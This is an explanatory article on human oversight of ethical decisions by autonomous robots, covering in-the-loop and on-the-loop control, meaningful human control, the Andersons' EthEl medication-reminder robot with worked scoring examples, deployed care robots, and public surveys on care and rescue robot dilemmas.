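# Human oversight of ethical choices by autonomous robots

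## What it means to put a person in a robot's decision loop

Human oversight of autonomous robots means leaving some of a robot's decisions, or the power to stop them, with a person. An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, makes plans and acts on them for stretches of time without outside control. Most of its decisions are technical, such as which wheel to turn or how hard to grip a cup, but some affect people's lives, rights or dignity. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how machines might behave ethically, have tried to program robots to make those choices by themselves. A common alternative is to give some or all of these choices to a person and leave the rest to the robot.

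Suppose a robot searching the site of a large accident detects a wounded adult with a good chance of recovery and a child in a worse state, and can reach only one of them in time. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, asked whether emergency systems should favour the casualty more likely to recover or attend to children first whatever their condition. Suppose another robot brings tablets to an elderly patient, who refuses to take them. The robot can accept the refusal, ask again later or call a nurse.

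Better engineering would help in both cases but wouldn't settle either. Sharper sensors would improve the estimate of the adult's odds without determining how much a child's youth should count against them. Better speech recognition would establish that the patient refused, but not whether her health outweighs her right to refuse. Formosa and Ryan point out in *Making Moral Machines* that a robot built only for safety would push her to take the tablets every time, because taking them is the safest option. Two people can agree on every fact of such a case and still disagree about what to do. Moral sensitivity is the term for how strongly a decision bears on welfare, rights or values, and some designs give it a score.

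### Where a person can enter

*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) adopts from earlier work a division of any robot task into sensing, planning and acting. For a moral choice, it helps to split planning into assessing the situation and choosing a response. The medication robot's camera and microphone register that the patient has pushed the cup away (sense). Software classifies this as a refusal rather than confusion or clumsiness, and estimates the harm of a missed dose (assess). It compares the available responses and picks one (choose). The robot then speaks, waits or sends a call (act), and the patient's next action becomes the new input.

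The overseer is the person with authority to make, approve, change or stop the choice. An operator drives or directly commands the robot, and one person may do both jobs. An overseer can enter the decision loop at four points.

| Entry point | Rescue robot | Medication robot | Weak spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or preferences set beforehand | The rescue service ranks casualties by chance of survival | The patient states which refusals a nurse must hear about | Situations that nobody foresaw |
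| Approval at the moment of choice | The robot waits until a medic picks the casualty | The robot waits until a nurse agrees to skip the dose | Delay, and approval out of habit |
| Supervision with override | A medic watches the video feed and can redirect the robot | A nurse sees the robot's plan and can cancel it | Fading attention, or a lost connection |
| Review afterwards | The service studies the log and changes the ranking | The care team reads a week of refusals and adjusts the rules | The harm has already happened |

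Advance rules are weak in new situations because, as Nallur notes, the designer has to decide beforehand which rules to include. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the weaknesses of the other forms of oversight. Approving each decision is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades over time, and reviews of overall performance catch harm to individuals late. The 2026 text proposes layering these forms according to the stakes, with individual approval only above a certain value or where the people affected are vulnerable. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports similar categories from the debate on autonomous weapons. In "boxed" autonomy a person confines the system to an operational box,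 in "denied" autonomy a person controls every critical event, and in "supervised" autonomy people monitor throughout and step in when required.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the robot acts only after a person has made or approved the choice. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the robot acts and nobody can step in at that moment. In a handover, the robot passes a decision to its overseer. In an override, the overseer takes back or reverses a decision that the robot had assigned to itself.

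*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a test for telling the first two apart, which is whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it wouldn't, the person is in the loop. If it would, the person can redirect the process but isn't necessary to it. An older ten-level scale of automation represents this difference as a single step between level five, where the computer acts if the human approves, and level six, where it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. The two versions of the medication robot might look almost identical on a nurse's screen, but if the nurse is busy at another bed, the robot that needs approval waits, while the one that only allows a veto skips the dose.

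The labels apply to individual decisions, so several can apply to one machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. For braking, the driver is out of the loop in the usual sense, but someone may have shaped the outcome in advance by adjusting the distance at which the brakes trigger. Baum and Laux classify such advance settings, along with periodic review, as further kinds of on-the-loop involvement, though the phrase more commonly refers to live supervision.

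*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes Baum and Laux's view that an approval step provides no oversight if the overseer approves as a matter of routine. Part of the problem is that the phrase "human in the loop" covers roles with little in common. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields: aviation, where the human is a user who must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses help train the model.

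Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor for most decision software. Early diagrams of remotely operated machines showed an actual loop, in which sensors sent information in and instructions went back to motors. Software that only issues decisions has no such return path, they argue, and "in the loop" drifts toward its office meaning of being kept informed. Robots do have the return path, so this objection to the term applies less to them. The criticism of the practice still applies in full, because oversight depends on what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention changes anything.

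### Variable autonomy

In variable autonomy, the share of decisions that a robot makes changes during the task. Reinmund and colleagues, who reviewed 42 papers on such robots, give the example of a disaster robot that a remote operator drives while the network holds, but that has to work more independently when the signal weakens. In another of their examples, a medication robot might only speak reminders to one person, but move about the house and do more for another who has dementia. Its role might also grow as a single patient's condition worsens. The patient may miss a dose if the robot has too little autonomy, or lose their sense of independence if it has too much.

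The same mechanism can sort choices by moral sensitivity, so that the robot makes the minor ones itself and hands the grave ones to a person. This leaves open who starts a change in autonomy, why and when, which Reinmund and colleagues find are the central questions in the research. It also raises what the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley called the automation conundrum. The more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its overseer is to know what is going on when they have to take over, as when a robot hands over one hard choice a week to someone who has spent the week on other things.

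### The argument for sharing the choice

The case for dividing ethical choices between robots and people assumes that robots are fast, consistent and able to go where people cannot, while people can judge context, be held accountable for a choice and give it legitimacy. It also assumes that a joint arrangement keeps the strengths of both, which would mean that the robot should do the work while a person makes, or can reverse, the choices with moral weight. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) argues for combining human flexibility, intuition and ethical reasoning with the computing power and precision of machines. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) is more cautious, arguing that algorithms may not fully capture ethical complexity, accountability and human dignity, and so should support professionals in medicine and criminal justice without replacing them.

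Speed and reach are the best-supported arguments for letting a robot decide without a person. Nallur warns that adding people to every decision after a large accident could slow both rescue and treatment, and *AI and Human Oversight*, which supports oversight, concedes the same for emergency medicine. Consistency is a weaker argument. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) observe that it benefits the public only if someone already knows the right answer. Otherwise the robot repeats one mistake on every ward. Consistency can also be fragile. Nallur describes a humanoid robot to which Vanderelst and Winfield added a "consequence engine", a layer of software that every few seconds predicted the results of the robot's planned action and assigned a large penalty to any result in which a person came to harm. Those penalties set the robot's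 whole order of priorities, and a small typing error in the code could have reversed it.

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) draws on a NATO research group for two requirements for human judgement. The person must understand the situation and the system well enough to make an informed choice, and must have enough time to make it. A medic watching rubble through a shaky camera may have neither the understanding nor the time. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, a habit known as automation bias. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite psychological research in which irrelevant features of a situation swayed people's moral judgements. They use it to doubt that building ethical machines will teach us much about human morality, but it also weakens the case for human judgement.

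A person's capacity to be held responsible is harder to replace. Even Susan and Michael Anderson, who build ethical software, accept that their machines lack the qualities needed for moral responsibility. In a joint reply with Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they argue that a machine's human designers and builders should be blamed for its misconduct. This supports having a person answer for the machine's choice, but it doesn't show that the person must be the overseer on shift. How the law divides blame among designers, builders and overseers is a separate matter.

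Legitimate authority over a robot's choices may also lie above its operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority, and possibly not an individual driver's idiosyncratic interpretation of them. By the same reasoning, a robot may have more reason to follow a ranking of casualties that a health service adopted openly than the snap judgment of whoever is operating it.

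The evidence is strongest against the premise that human and machine strengths add up. Wilson and colleagues report a survey by Vaccaro and co-workers of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved performance on creative tasks but reduced it on decisions. Adding a person also lowered performance when the AI was better than the person, but otherwise the combination outperformed both. If that pattern holds for robots, the benefit of human judgement will shrink as the robots get better. The comparison measures performance, though, and a team that performs worse than its machine alone can still include someone who can answer for what it did. Accountability is therefore a stronger reason to share the choice with a person than the prospect of better choices.

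### Whether robots should make moral choices at all

van Wynsberghe and Robbins would keep moral reasoning out of robots. Their target is the artificial moral agent, a robot that reasons morally about a situation without a person's input at the time, and in a way that goes beyond safety. Defenders of such robots often say that they are inevitable, since robots are entering hospitals, care homes and armies. van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that being in a morally charged situation is one thing and being given a moral role is another. A therapy dog works among vulnerable people, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, deals in life and death, yet it only informs the phone operator, who keeps the decision.

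Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that engineers can already address physical harm without giving machines moral reasoning. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws around small children. Moral reasoning would require a standard for the good choice, and philosophers have not agreed on one. For example, if a robot fetches an elderly person a fourth glass of wine on request, it is unclear whether it is being misused or doing its job. Even a robot that judged well might leave people out of practice at judging for themselves. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots marketed as having ethical reasoning skills.

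Formosa and Ryan accept the point for toasters, but not for machines that must weigh one person's safety against another's, could rescue someone by acting, or face a conflict between safety and another value. Their objection covers cases where passing the judgement to a human would be impossible, too slow or too inefficient. Their main example is emergency braking, because a car about to crash has no time to consult anyone. Ben Byford argues similarly in the reply by Poulsen and colleagues. He cites research that found it optimistic to expect passengers to stay alert, and suspects that it may be safer never to return control to them at short notice. The number of decisions can also be a problem, because a robot that refers everything to its overseers will soon send them more questions than they can answer.

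This reply establishes that no person can choose at the moment of the crash, but it is less clear that the car must therefore reason morally. The simplest moral agent in Formosa and Ryan's paper is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves toward the smaller number. They call it a moral agent because its program explicitly represents a moral principle. A critic could describe the same car as carrying out a decision its makers made years before. So far, the disagreement is only about what to call the car. The substantive disagreement is about situations the makers never imagined, where a fixed rule may go badly wrong. van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict the robot to places where such situations do not arise. This is partly possible on roads, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for autonomous vehicles, but hardly possible in a collapsed building.

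The argument from speed is also much weaker on the ward, because there is usually time to phone someone when a patient refuses a tablet. The Andersons recommend keeping people in the loop where there is no agreement about the ethics. Formosa and Ryan reply that disagreement has never excused anyone from making a choice that a situation forces on them. These positions are more compatible than the tone of the debate suggests. Disagreement is a reason to ask a person if there is time, but someone has to settle the rule beforehand for cases where there isn't.

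### Meaningful human control

Being in the loop guarantees little, so the debate on autonomous weapons produced a more demanding phrase, "meaningful human control." Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed this idea into a theory that researchers have since applied to cars, surgical robots and medical software. They note that a person who only presses a button when a light comes on is in the loop but lacks the information or options to influence the outcome. Their theory adapts an account of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that mechanism to include the robot and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

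Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons or the morally relevant facts had been different, the robot's behaviour would have differed accordingly. A system can produce good results without meeting this requirement. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it was detecting snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The relevant reasons can be those of the operator, designers, legislators or others along the chain. Tracking comes in degrees, and *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* stresses that it concerns how well behaviour follows reasons more than who is physically steering.

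Tracing requires at least one person, involved in designing or using the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Tracing fails here because the two kinds of understanding are split between the groups, and no single person has both.

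The same thing can happen on a hospital ward. Suppose a medication robot reliably distinguishes a considered refusal from a confused one. It accepts the first and fetches help for the second, and would have acted differently had the patient's state been different. This is what the nurses would want, so the robot meets the tracking condition. Its engineers know that it may skip two doses before it calls anyone, but they regard clinical decisions as the hospital's business. The head nurse accepts responsibility for the ward but believes that the robot calls every time. Tracing therefore fails even before anything goes wrong, because no one both understands the robot and accepts responsibility for its actions.

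Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 with a safety driver on board. Designating that driver as responsible would not be enough to achieve tracing, a condition of meaningful human control, because the responsible person also needs suitable training and a practical way to act. Meaningful control can also exist with nobody in the loop. Van der Waa and colleagues allow for robots that act alone, provided that their conduct fits human values and ethical guidelines and that people experience control, for instance because they gave the instructions beforehand and confirm that the robots follow them.

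Meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions. The concept is also hard to apply, and Calvert finds that it still gives too little explicit guidance for safety-critical systems.

Kozlovski adds a problem that also applies to the accident site. Tracking seems to assume that the reasons, once weighed, favour one action, but sometimes they do not. A robot could register every reason for going to the adult and every reason for going to the child and still have no single answer to follow. It would go to one of them anyway, perhaps because of a tie-breaking line of code that a programmer never thought of as a moral choice. A medic would have no better answer, but could commit to one and explain it to the families afterwards. This is a more modest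 reason for giving a person the choice than superior human judgement, and it applies only when there is time to ask.

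## A medication robot that decides when to call a doctor

Susan and Michael Anderson built EthEl, short for ethical elder care robot, which judges for itself which refusals of medicine a doctor should hear about. It reminds a patient to take a medicine, accepts a refusal while little is at stake and notifies an overseer once the stakes are high enough. A robot on a hospital ward usually has time to ask someone about a refusal, but one that reported every refusal would save the staff little work.

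*Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' 2010 article in Scientific American, describes how they ran the decision principle on Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find the patient, walk over with the medicine, talk about it in ordinary language and e-mail the overseer. It had to decide only whether and when to remind the patient, whether to accept a refusal and whether to notify the overseer. To the Andersons' knowledge, no earlier robot had relied on an ethical principle to determine its actions. The Andersons also use the name EthEl for a more capable robot that they only imagined, which would fetch books and carry messages around a care home.

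### What the doctor enters

The overseer, typically a physician, first tells the robot when the medicine is due. The overseer then enters the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop, and the greatest benefit expected from taking it and how long it would take to lose that benefit.

The robot uses these entries to score its options against three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. A score is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The Andersons treat each duty as prima facie, meaning that it binds unless another duty outweighs it. For example, preventing serious harm can justify breaking a trivial promise.

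The scores change over time. Soon after the dose is due, a refusal does the patient little harm, and reporting it would intrude on their choice for no good reason. As the harm approaches, notifying the doctor scores higher on avoiding harm and staying silent scores lower. The robot compares reminding with not reminding in the same way. Reminding the patient too often or notifying the doctor too soon scores lower on respecting autonomy.

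### A principle learned from ethicists

The robot's duties conflict whenever a patient refuses something useful, so it needs a principle for deciding which duty takes priority. According to Scientific American, the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The robot challenges a decision by reminding the patient again or telling the overseer, and it never forces anyone to take a tablet.

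A machine-learning program derived this principle from a related dilemma, in which a patient has rejected a recommended treatment and a health-care worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The program learned from four of the dilemma's 18 possible cases and then gave the answer that ethicists favoured in the other 14. For EthEl, the Andersons replaced "trying again" with "notifying the overseer".

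The principle for health-care workers applied only if the patient's decision was not fully autonomous, for instance because pain, medication or irrational fear had affected it. The robot's version drops this condition and assumes that the patient is a competent adult. A patient who has thought hard about a drug's side effects and declines it will therefore be reported as readily as one who is confused.

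The Andersons later built GenEth, a program that learns principles through a dialogue with an ethicist (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). The ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, states which is right, and lists the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy, with a degree for each. GenEth starts from a principle so general that it ranks every action above every other. It then raises the minimum scores in that principle until the principle no longer allows anything the ethicist called wrong. If this also excludes something the ethicist called right, GenEth adds an alternative test to cover it. When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to find a feature that separates them or use a wider scale. The Andersons used a set of separate tests rather than a weighted sum because they had proved that fixed weights could not capture how the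 duties interact.

To check the principles, five ethicists answered 28 questions on medication reminding, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. That figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because about 60% of the questions came from cases on which GenEth had trained, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, the total is 95 of 112, or 85%. The most contested topic was whether to ask a patient to reconsider treatment, the dilemma that produced EthEl's original principle. Agreement was clearer on medication reminding.

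In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) expect this kind of agreement to be common because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. The Andersons would keep people in the loop where ethicists disagree. Under that rule, reminding patients is a reasonable job for a robot, but persuading them to accept treatment is more doubtful.

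### From refusal to notification

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the GenEth principle for medication reminding in numbers. The robot subtracts the scores for not notifying from the scores for notifying. Notifying is preferable if the differences pass any one of three tests:

- **Harm:** notifying is at least 1 better at minimising harm.
- **Benefit:** notifying is at least 3 better at maximising benefit.
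- **Autonomy:** notifying is at most 1 worse on autonomy, at most 1 worse on harm and at most 3 worse on benefit.

Scores run from −1 to +1 for harm and autonomy, and from −2 to +2 for benefit. Suppose a medicine is due at 10:00. The doctor enters a maximum harm of one degree, which takes three hours to develop, and a maximum benefit of two degrees, which the patient loses steadily over four hours. The table counts only whole degrees and lists scores in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

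| Time | Notify | Do not notify | Difference | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, the patient refuses | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −2) | Accept the refusal |
| 12:00, one degree of benefit lost | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | Keep waiting |
| 13:00, harm sets in | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | (2, 2, −2) | Notify the doctor |

At 10:00, notifying fails every test because it would gain nothing and score 2 points worse on autonomy. By noon it scores 2 points better on benefit, still short of the required 3. At 13:00 it scores 2 points better on harm and passes the harm test, so the robot sends its e-mail. The 13:00 scores for harm and autonomy come from Anderson and Anderson's example, but the medicine and its timetable are invented.

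The thresholds follow from the way the two actions mirror each other. Each degree of harm or benefit at stake adds one point to notifying and takes one from staying silent, so it changes the difference by two. One degree of harm is therefore enough to trigger a notification, but it takes two degrees of benefit. If the doctor had entered no harm, the robot would have sent a notification at 14:00, when the difference in benefit reached 4. With no harm and only one degree of benefit, as might suit a vitamin tablet, it would never have reported the refusal.

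The same paper also describes how a refusal might unfold in a care home. A resident who is busy talking tells the robot that he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts this because little is at stake. By the time it returns to remind him again, a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. He ignores the second reminder. The robot explains why it cannot accept another delay, and when he still does not agree, it goes to find a nurse.

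### Seven duties and six actions

With the roboticist Vincent Berenz, the Andersons extended the method to a robot with more to do. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list ten things that the robot can perceive, including a low battery, a refused medicine, an ignored warning and a person who has stayed immobile. From these perceptions it scores six actions against seven duties. Their published table captures one moment:

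| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stay ready | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Avoid harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

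Here the robot uses its principle to rank reminding first, because only reminding honours a commitment, and this outweighs the good the robot might do by looking for another task. The robot repeats the ranking about ten times a second, so the order can change as soon as the patient answers or the battery runs down.

Warning and notifying have identical scores except on autonomy, where warning lowers the score by 1 and notifying lowers it by 2, probably because notifying involves someone other than the patient. The robot will therefore prefer to warn unless another score changes in favor of notifying. Its separate perceptions for a refusal, a warning and an ignored warning suggest that it would warn after a refusal and notify after the warning is ignored. The patient would then have a chance to reconsider before anyone else heard about the refusal, but the three-duty principle does not guarantee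 this.

In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report building this version in simulation and on a real robot. The duty to prevent immobility also extends the method beyond medicine. A person who has fallen and can't get up is persistently immobile, but so is someone asleep in a chair. The robot has to tell them apart before its scores are much use.

### What the person decides and what the robot decides

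People make several of the important choices before EthEl starts work. Ethicists judge the cases it learns from, its designers choose the duties and the scales, and the doctor enters the harm and benefit of each medicine. EthEl then decides when to remind the patient, whether to accept a refusal, and when a problem is serious enough to report. A robot that uses a moral sensitivity score to decide which choices to hand over divides the work similarly, but EthEl never combines its duties into one figure.

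The doctor is out of the loop when the robot decides not to report a patient's refusal, because without a message the doctor cannot approve or override that decision. The doctor gains authority over the refusal only if the robot decides to notify them. The robot then hands over the decision, and the doctor chooses whether to telephone, visit, change the prescription or respect the refusal.

The doctor's entries have more influence than this division suggests. In the example above, a difference of one degree of harm determined whether the robot called after three hours or four. For a medicine with one degree of benefit, the same difference would determine whether it called at all. A doctor who doesn't know the thresholds may enter "some benefit" without realising that the robot will then never call, and the robot would follow that instruction even though the doctor didn't intend it.

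### Missed alarms and needless alarms

An error in any of the robot's inputs can keep it from notifying the doctor when it should. The doctor's estimate may not suit this patient, even if it suits most, or the robot may record a tablet as swallowed when it is still in the patient's pocket. The principle has no term for uncertainty. Anderson and Anderson leave other parts of the system to estimate how likely a score is to be correct, so a robot with only weak evidence that the patient took the tablet may apply the principle as if that were certain. Even when the robot correctly decides to notify the doctor, the e-mail may go unread.

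Needless alarms come instead from the GenEth scale for medication reminding, which has only one degree of harm. A few hours of discomfort and a medical emergency therefore score the same once they begin. The doctor's timetable distinguishes them by when the harm begins, not by how bad it is. A robot that treats every harm as reportable will miss fewer serious refusals, but it will also report trivial ones, intruding on the patient and taking up the doctor's time. We can't tell from the ethicists' agreement how often either error would occur, because they judged written cases in which the facts were already settled.

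Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, propose a simpler approach for a hypothetical care robot. Health workers, carers and patients would agree on rules in advance, each with its exceptions. If a patient refuses a critical and urgent medicine, such as insulin, the robot calls for support within one minute. If the medicine is critical but can wait, such as an antibiotic, it calls within two hours. If the medicine isn't critical, the robot accepts the refusal and calls for support after the tenth refusal.

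A nurse could read these rules and object to them, which is harder to do with a list of score differences. The counter also accounts for the possibility that ten harmless refusals may together be a sign of trouble, which EthEl's principle cannot express. But with a limit of ten, a patient could skip a daily supplement for ten days before anyone heard about it. The rules for critical medicines also go further than EthEl by requiring the robot to administer a medicine the patient has refused, as well as call for support.

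Turning the rules into code also introduced an error. Under the written rules, refusal of a critical medicine of moderate urgency falls under the two-hour limit. In the code, that limit applies only when urgency is below medium, so the same refusal would bring support within one minute. The error is easy to correct on paper, but ward staff might learn of it only from a run of unexplained calls.

Extra calls matter because robots do not reliably save work. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (Tamir, 2025) cites Wright's study of a Japanese nursing home that was trying out care robots. The robots did not save labour, and the new tasks involved more interaction with them than with the residents. This finding concerns care robots in general, not alarms, but it undermines the assumption that staff will have time for whatever a robot refers to them.

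### Care robots and home systems in use

Care robots in use do simpler jobs than EthEl. According to Tamir, their deployment is at the concept-study stage in settings such as hospitals and nursing homes. Her examples include Moxi, which delivered instruments and specimens on a COVID-19 ward, and Grace, which takes patients' temperatures with a thermal camera and measures their responsiveness. Neither job requires the robot to weigh a patient's refusal against the harm of a missed dose.

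ElliQ, a companion robot for the home, comes closer. Berlinger et al. (2026) describe it as resembling a desk lamp, with no face and a touch screen beside it. It keeps track of the user's medicines by itself, can offer to set up a phone or video call, and can notify a caregiver, who need not be a doctor, if the user isn't feeling well. The Andersons designed EthEl for a different case, in which a patient feels fine but declines a blood-pressure tablet. ElliQ also sits on a table by an armchair, so someone who falls in another room is likely to need a separate way of calling for help, such as a wearable alarm.

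Some home-care products handle missed medicines without a robot. GrandCare's *Medication Rules* explains how to set up alerts through an online portal. The person setting a rule chooses a condition and an action, and the system can alert caregivers when the resident presses an on-screen button to acknowledge a dose or fails to press it. A person therefore decides in advance that a missed acknowledgement warrants a message, and the software does not assess how important the medicine is. Because the software detects only the button press, it misses cases where a resident presses the button without taking the tablet, and it sends a needless alert when a resident takes the tablet but forgets the button.

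Ethelcare, a British company with no connection to EthEl, uses remote staff to remind clients to take their medicines and to monitor them as they do, through a 16-inch device in the home. The company advertises a pace of six clients an hour. A worker can notice hesitation, ask about it and decide immediately whether to tell someone. This restores human judgement when a patient refuses medicine, but it also brings an outsider into the patient's home through a screen.

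### Privacy and the remote operator

Privacy is not among EthEl's three duties or the later robot's seven. The nearest substitute is the autonomy score, which counts against notifying anyone, regardless of who receives the message. But a patient may care a great deal about who is told. Someone who has stopped taking an antidepressant might be content for a doctor to know but dismayed if a son or daughter found out. A robot could account for this by treating notification of each recipient as a separate action, scored according to what the patient has agreed to. Robohub put a related case to its readers, asking what a home robot should do when an elderly woman called Annie refuses her medication.

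Letting a remote operator see through the robot's camera reveals more than sending a notification, which can be a single sentence. During a medication visit, the operator could see the labels on the medicine boxes, the state of the kitchen, what the patient is wearing and anyone else in the room. A mobile robot can show more than a fixed screen, and an operator steering it needs to see where it is going. Because a visiting nurse has to knock, the patient also gets more warning from a nurse than from a remote operator.

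Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, tested how different ways of operating a household robot affect people's sense of control. They showed 21 participants a video of a robot and described four versions: one that acted by itself, one that learned from the user's demonstrations, one that the user drove, and one that a hired professional drove remotely. The professional could log in at any time while the robot was on. Participants rated their sense of control over each version on a five-point scale.

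The rating fell by about 2.0 points when a third party operated or programmed the robot, and by about 0.9 when the robot acted by itself. Both effects applied to the fully autonomous robot, since its manufacturer had programmed it, but they overlapped and together lowered the rating by about 1.9 points. Participants therefore felt about as little control over this robot as over one operated by a third party. They felt much more control over the version that learned from the user, even though it also acted autonomously.

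The study was small, and all its participants were between 18 and 34, so it is weak evidence of how an 85-year-old would feel. Its scenarios included a robot fetching prescribed medicine for someone recovering from surgery. For high-risk tasks like this, participants more strongly preferred robots that left them in control, though their trust in the remote operator also affected their choices.

These results suggest a change to EthEl that would need no new mathematics. The doctor currently supplies all the information about a medicine, and the calculation represents the patient only by an autonomy score that someone else chose. The patient could instead decide, while well, which refusals the robot should report, to whom, and whether anyone may look through its camera. A competent patient might forbid any report of a dangerous refusal. Under the Andersons' principle, the robot would override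 this instruction as soon as harm was due, but a doctor who took the patient's autonomy seriously might not.

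## Surveys of what people want care and rescue robots to do

EthEl's principle came from the judgements of a few ethicists. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu and the computer engineer Yu Bai would rather train robots on the judgements of anyone willing to fill in a questionnaire. They describe the plan on the website of their project at California State University, Fullerton, *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Social Robots*. Members of the public read short dilemmas and say what the robot should do. A learning program then trains on their answers, so that an autonomous robot will choose roughly as people would.

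The project's name uses "human in the loop" in the machine-learning sense, meaning people whose answers help to train a program. Once the trained robot is working with a patient, those people influence it only through the advice they gave beforehand.

### The Fullerton dilemmas

The survey has four sets of 15 scenarios, in English, Chinese and Spanish. Two sets cover whether a care robot should help someone die and whether it should lie or keep an owner's secret. The other two cover whom a disaster robot should save first and whether it should obey a human order that conflicts with its own standards. For the rescue set, Liu and Bai ask whether age, gender, social status, merit, the number of victims or their chance of survival should determine who is saved first. Respondents also give their age, sex, location and family background, and say whether they work in health care or disaster response.

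Liu's *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project* aims to find out which virtue people rank higher when two conflict, such as loyalty and humaneness, or obedience and righteousness.

In ten of the 15 assisted-suicide scenarios, a person asks a care robot for help to die. These people include a healthy 92-year-old man who no longer wants to live, a 72-year-old woman with terminal cancer, a 28-year-old man with severe depression, and a 14-year-old girl with advanced bone cancer whose parents want to keep looking for treatment. In three more scenarios, a husband or parents ask on behalf of someone who can't. The last two involve a conflict between the patient and the family. In one, a woman in a vegetative state had often told her robot that she would never want a ventilator, but she left nothing in writing and her family wants to keep her alive. In the other, a bad-tempered 94-year-old woman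 is unconscious after a fall, and her adult children tell the robot to leave her alone.

With enough answers, Liu and Bai could look for the facts that change people's minds, but this is hard because the scenarios differ in several facts at once. In one, a dying man asks his robot to steal a drug and end his life without his doctors' knowledge. A respondent who answers no may object to the killing, the theft or the secrecy, and a program that receives only the "no" has no way to identify the reason. Some of the wording is also loaded. For example, the California State University, Fullerton questionnaire refers to a woman's "miserable existence". A "yes" favours death in 14 of the scenarios but rescue in the case of the 94-year-old, so someone has to recode the answers before any program learns from them.

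The sample is another weakness. Liu advertised the survey on a blog about Chinese philosophy and asked readers to pass it on to students, friends and family. Anyone can take part, but the respondents are only those who saw the link and chose to answer. Few of them are likely to be frail, and even fewer are likely to have been trapped in a collapsed building.

The survey opened in March 2022. Liu (2022) presented a partial result in *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Care Robots and Confucian Virtue Ethics* and argued that Confucian virtue ethics can meet people's expectations of care robots. The project's website lists the survey questions but not how many people gave each answer.

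### Confucian rules for robots

Liu (2023), in *Confucian robotic ethics*, draws rules for robots from the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius. The first is loyalty, which requires a robot above all to fulfil its assigned role. Liu takes loyalty to mean faithfulness to that role and its duties, not obedience to a superior, and notes that Confucius expected a loyal minister to advise the ruler. The second is reciprocity, or not doing to others what you would not want for yourself. A robot wants nothing for itself, so Liu would give it a ranking of human preferences and forbid it to impose what people want least while it has another option. A rule of trustworthiness follows, but it does not ban every lie.

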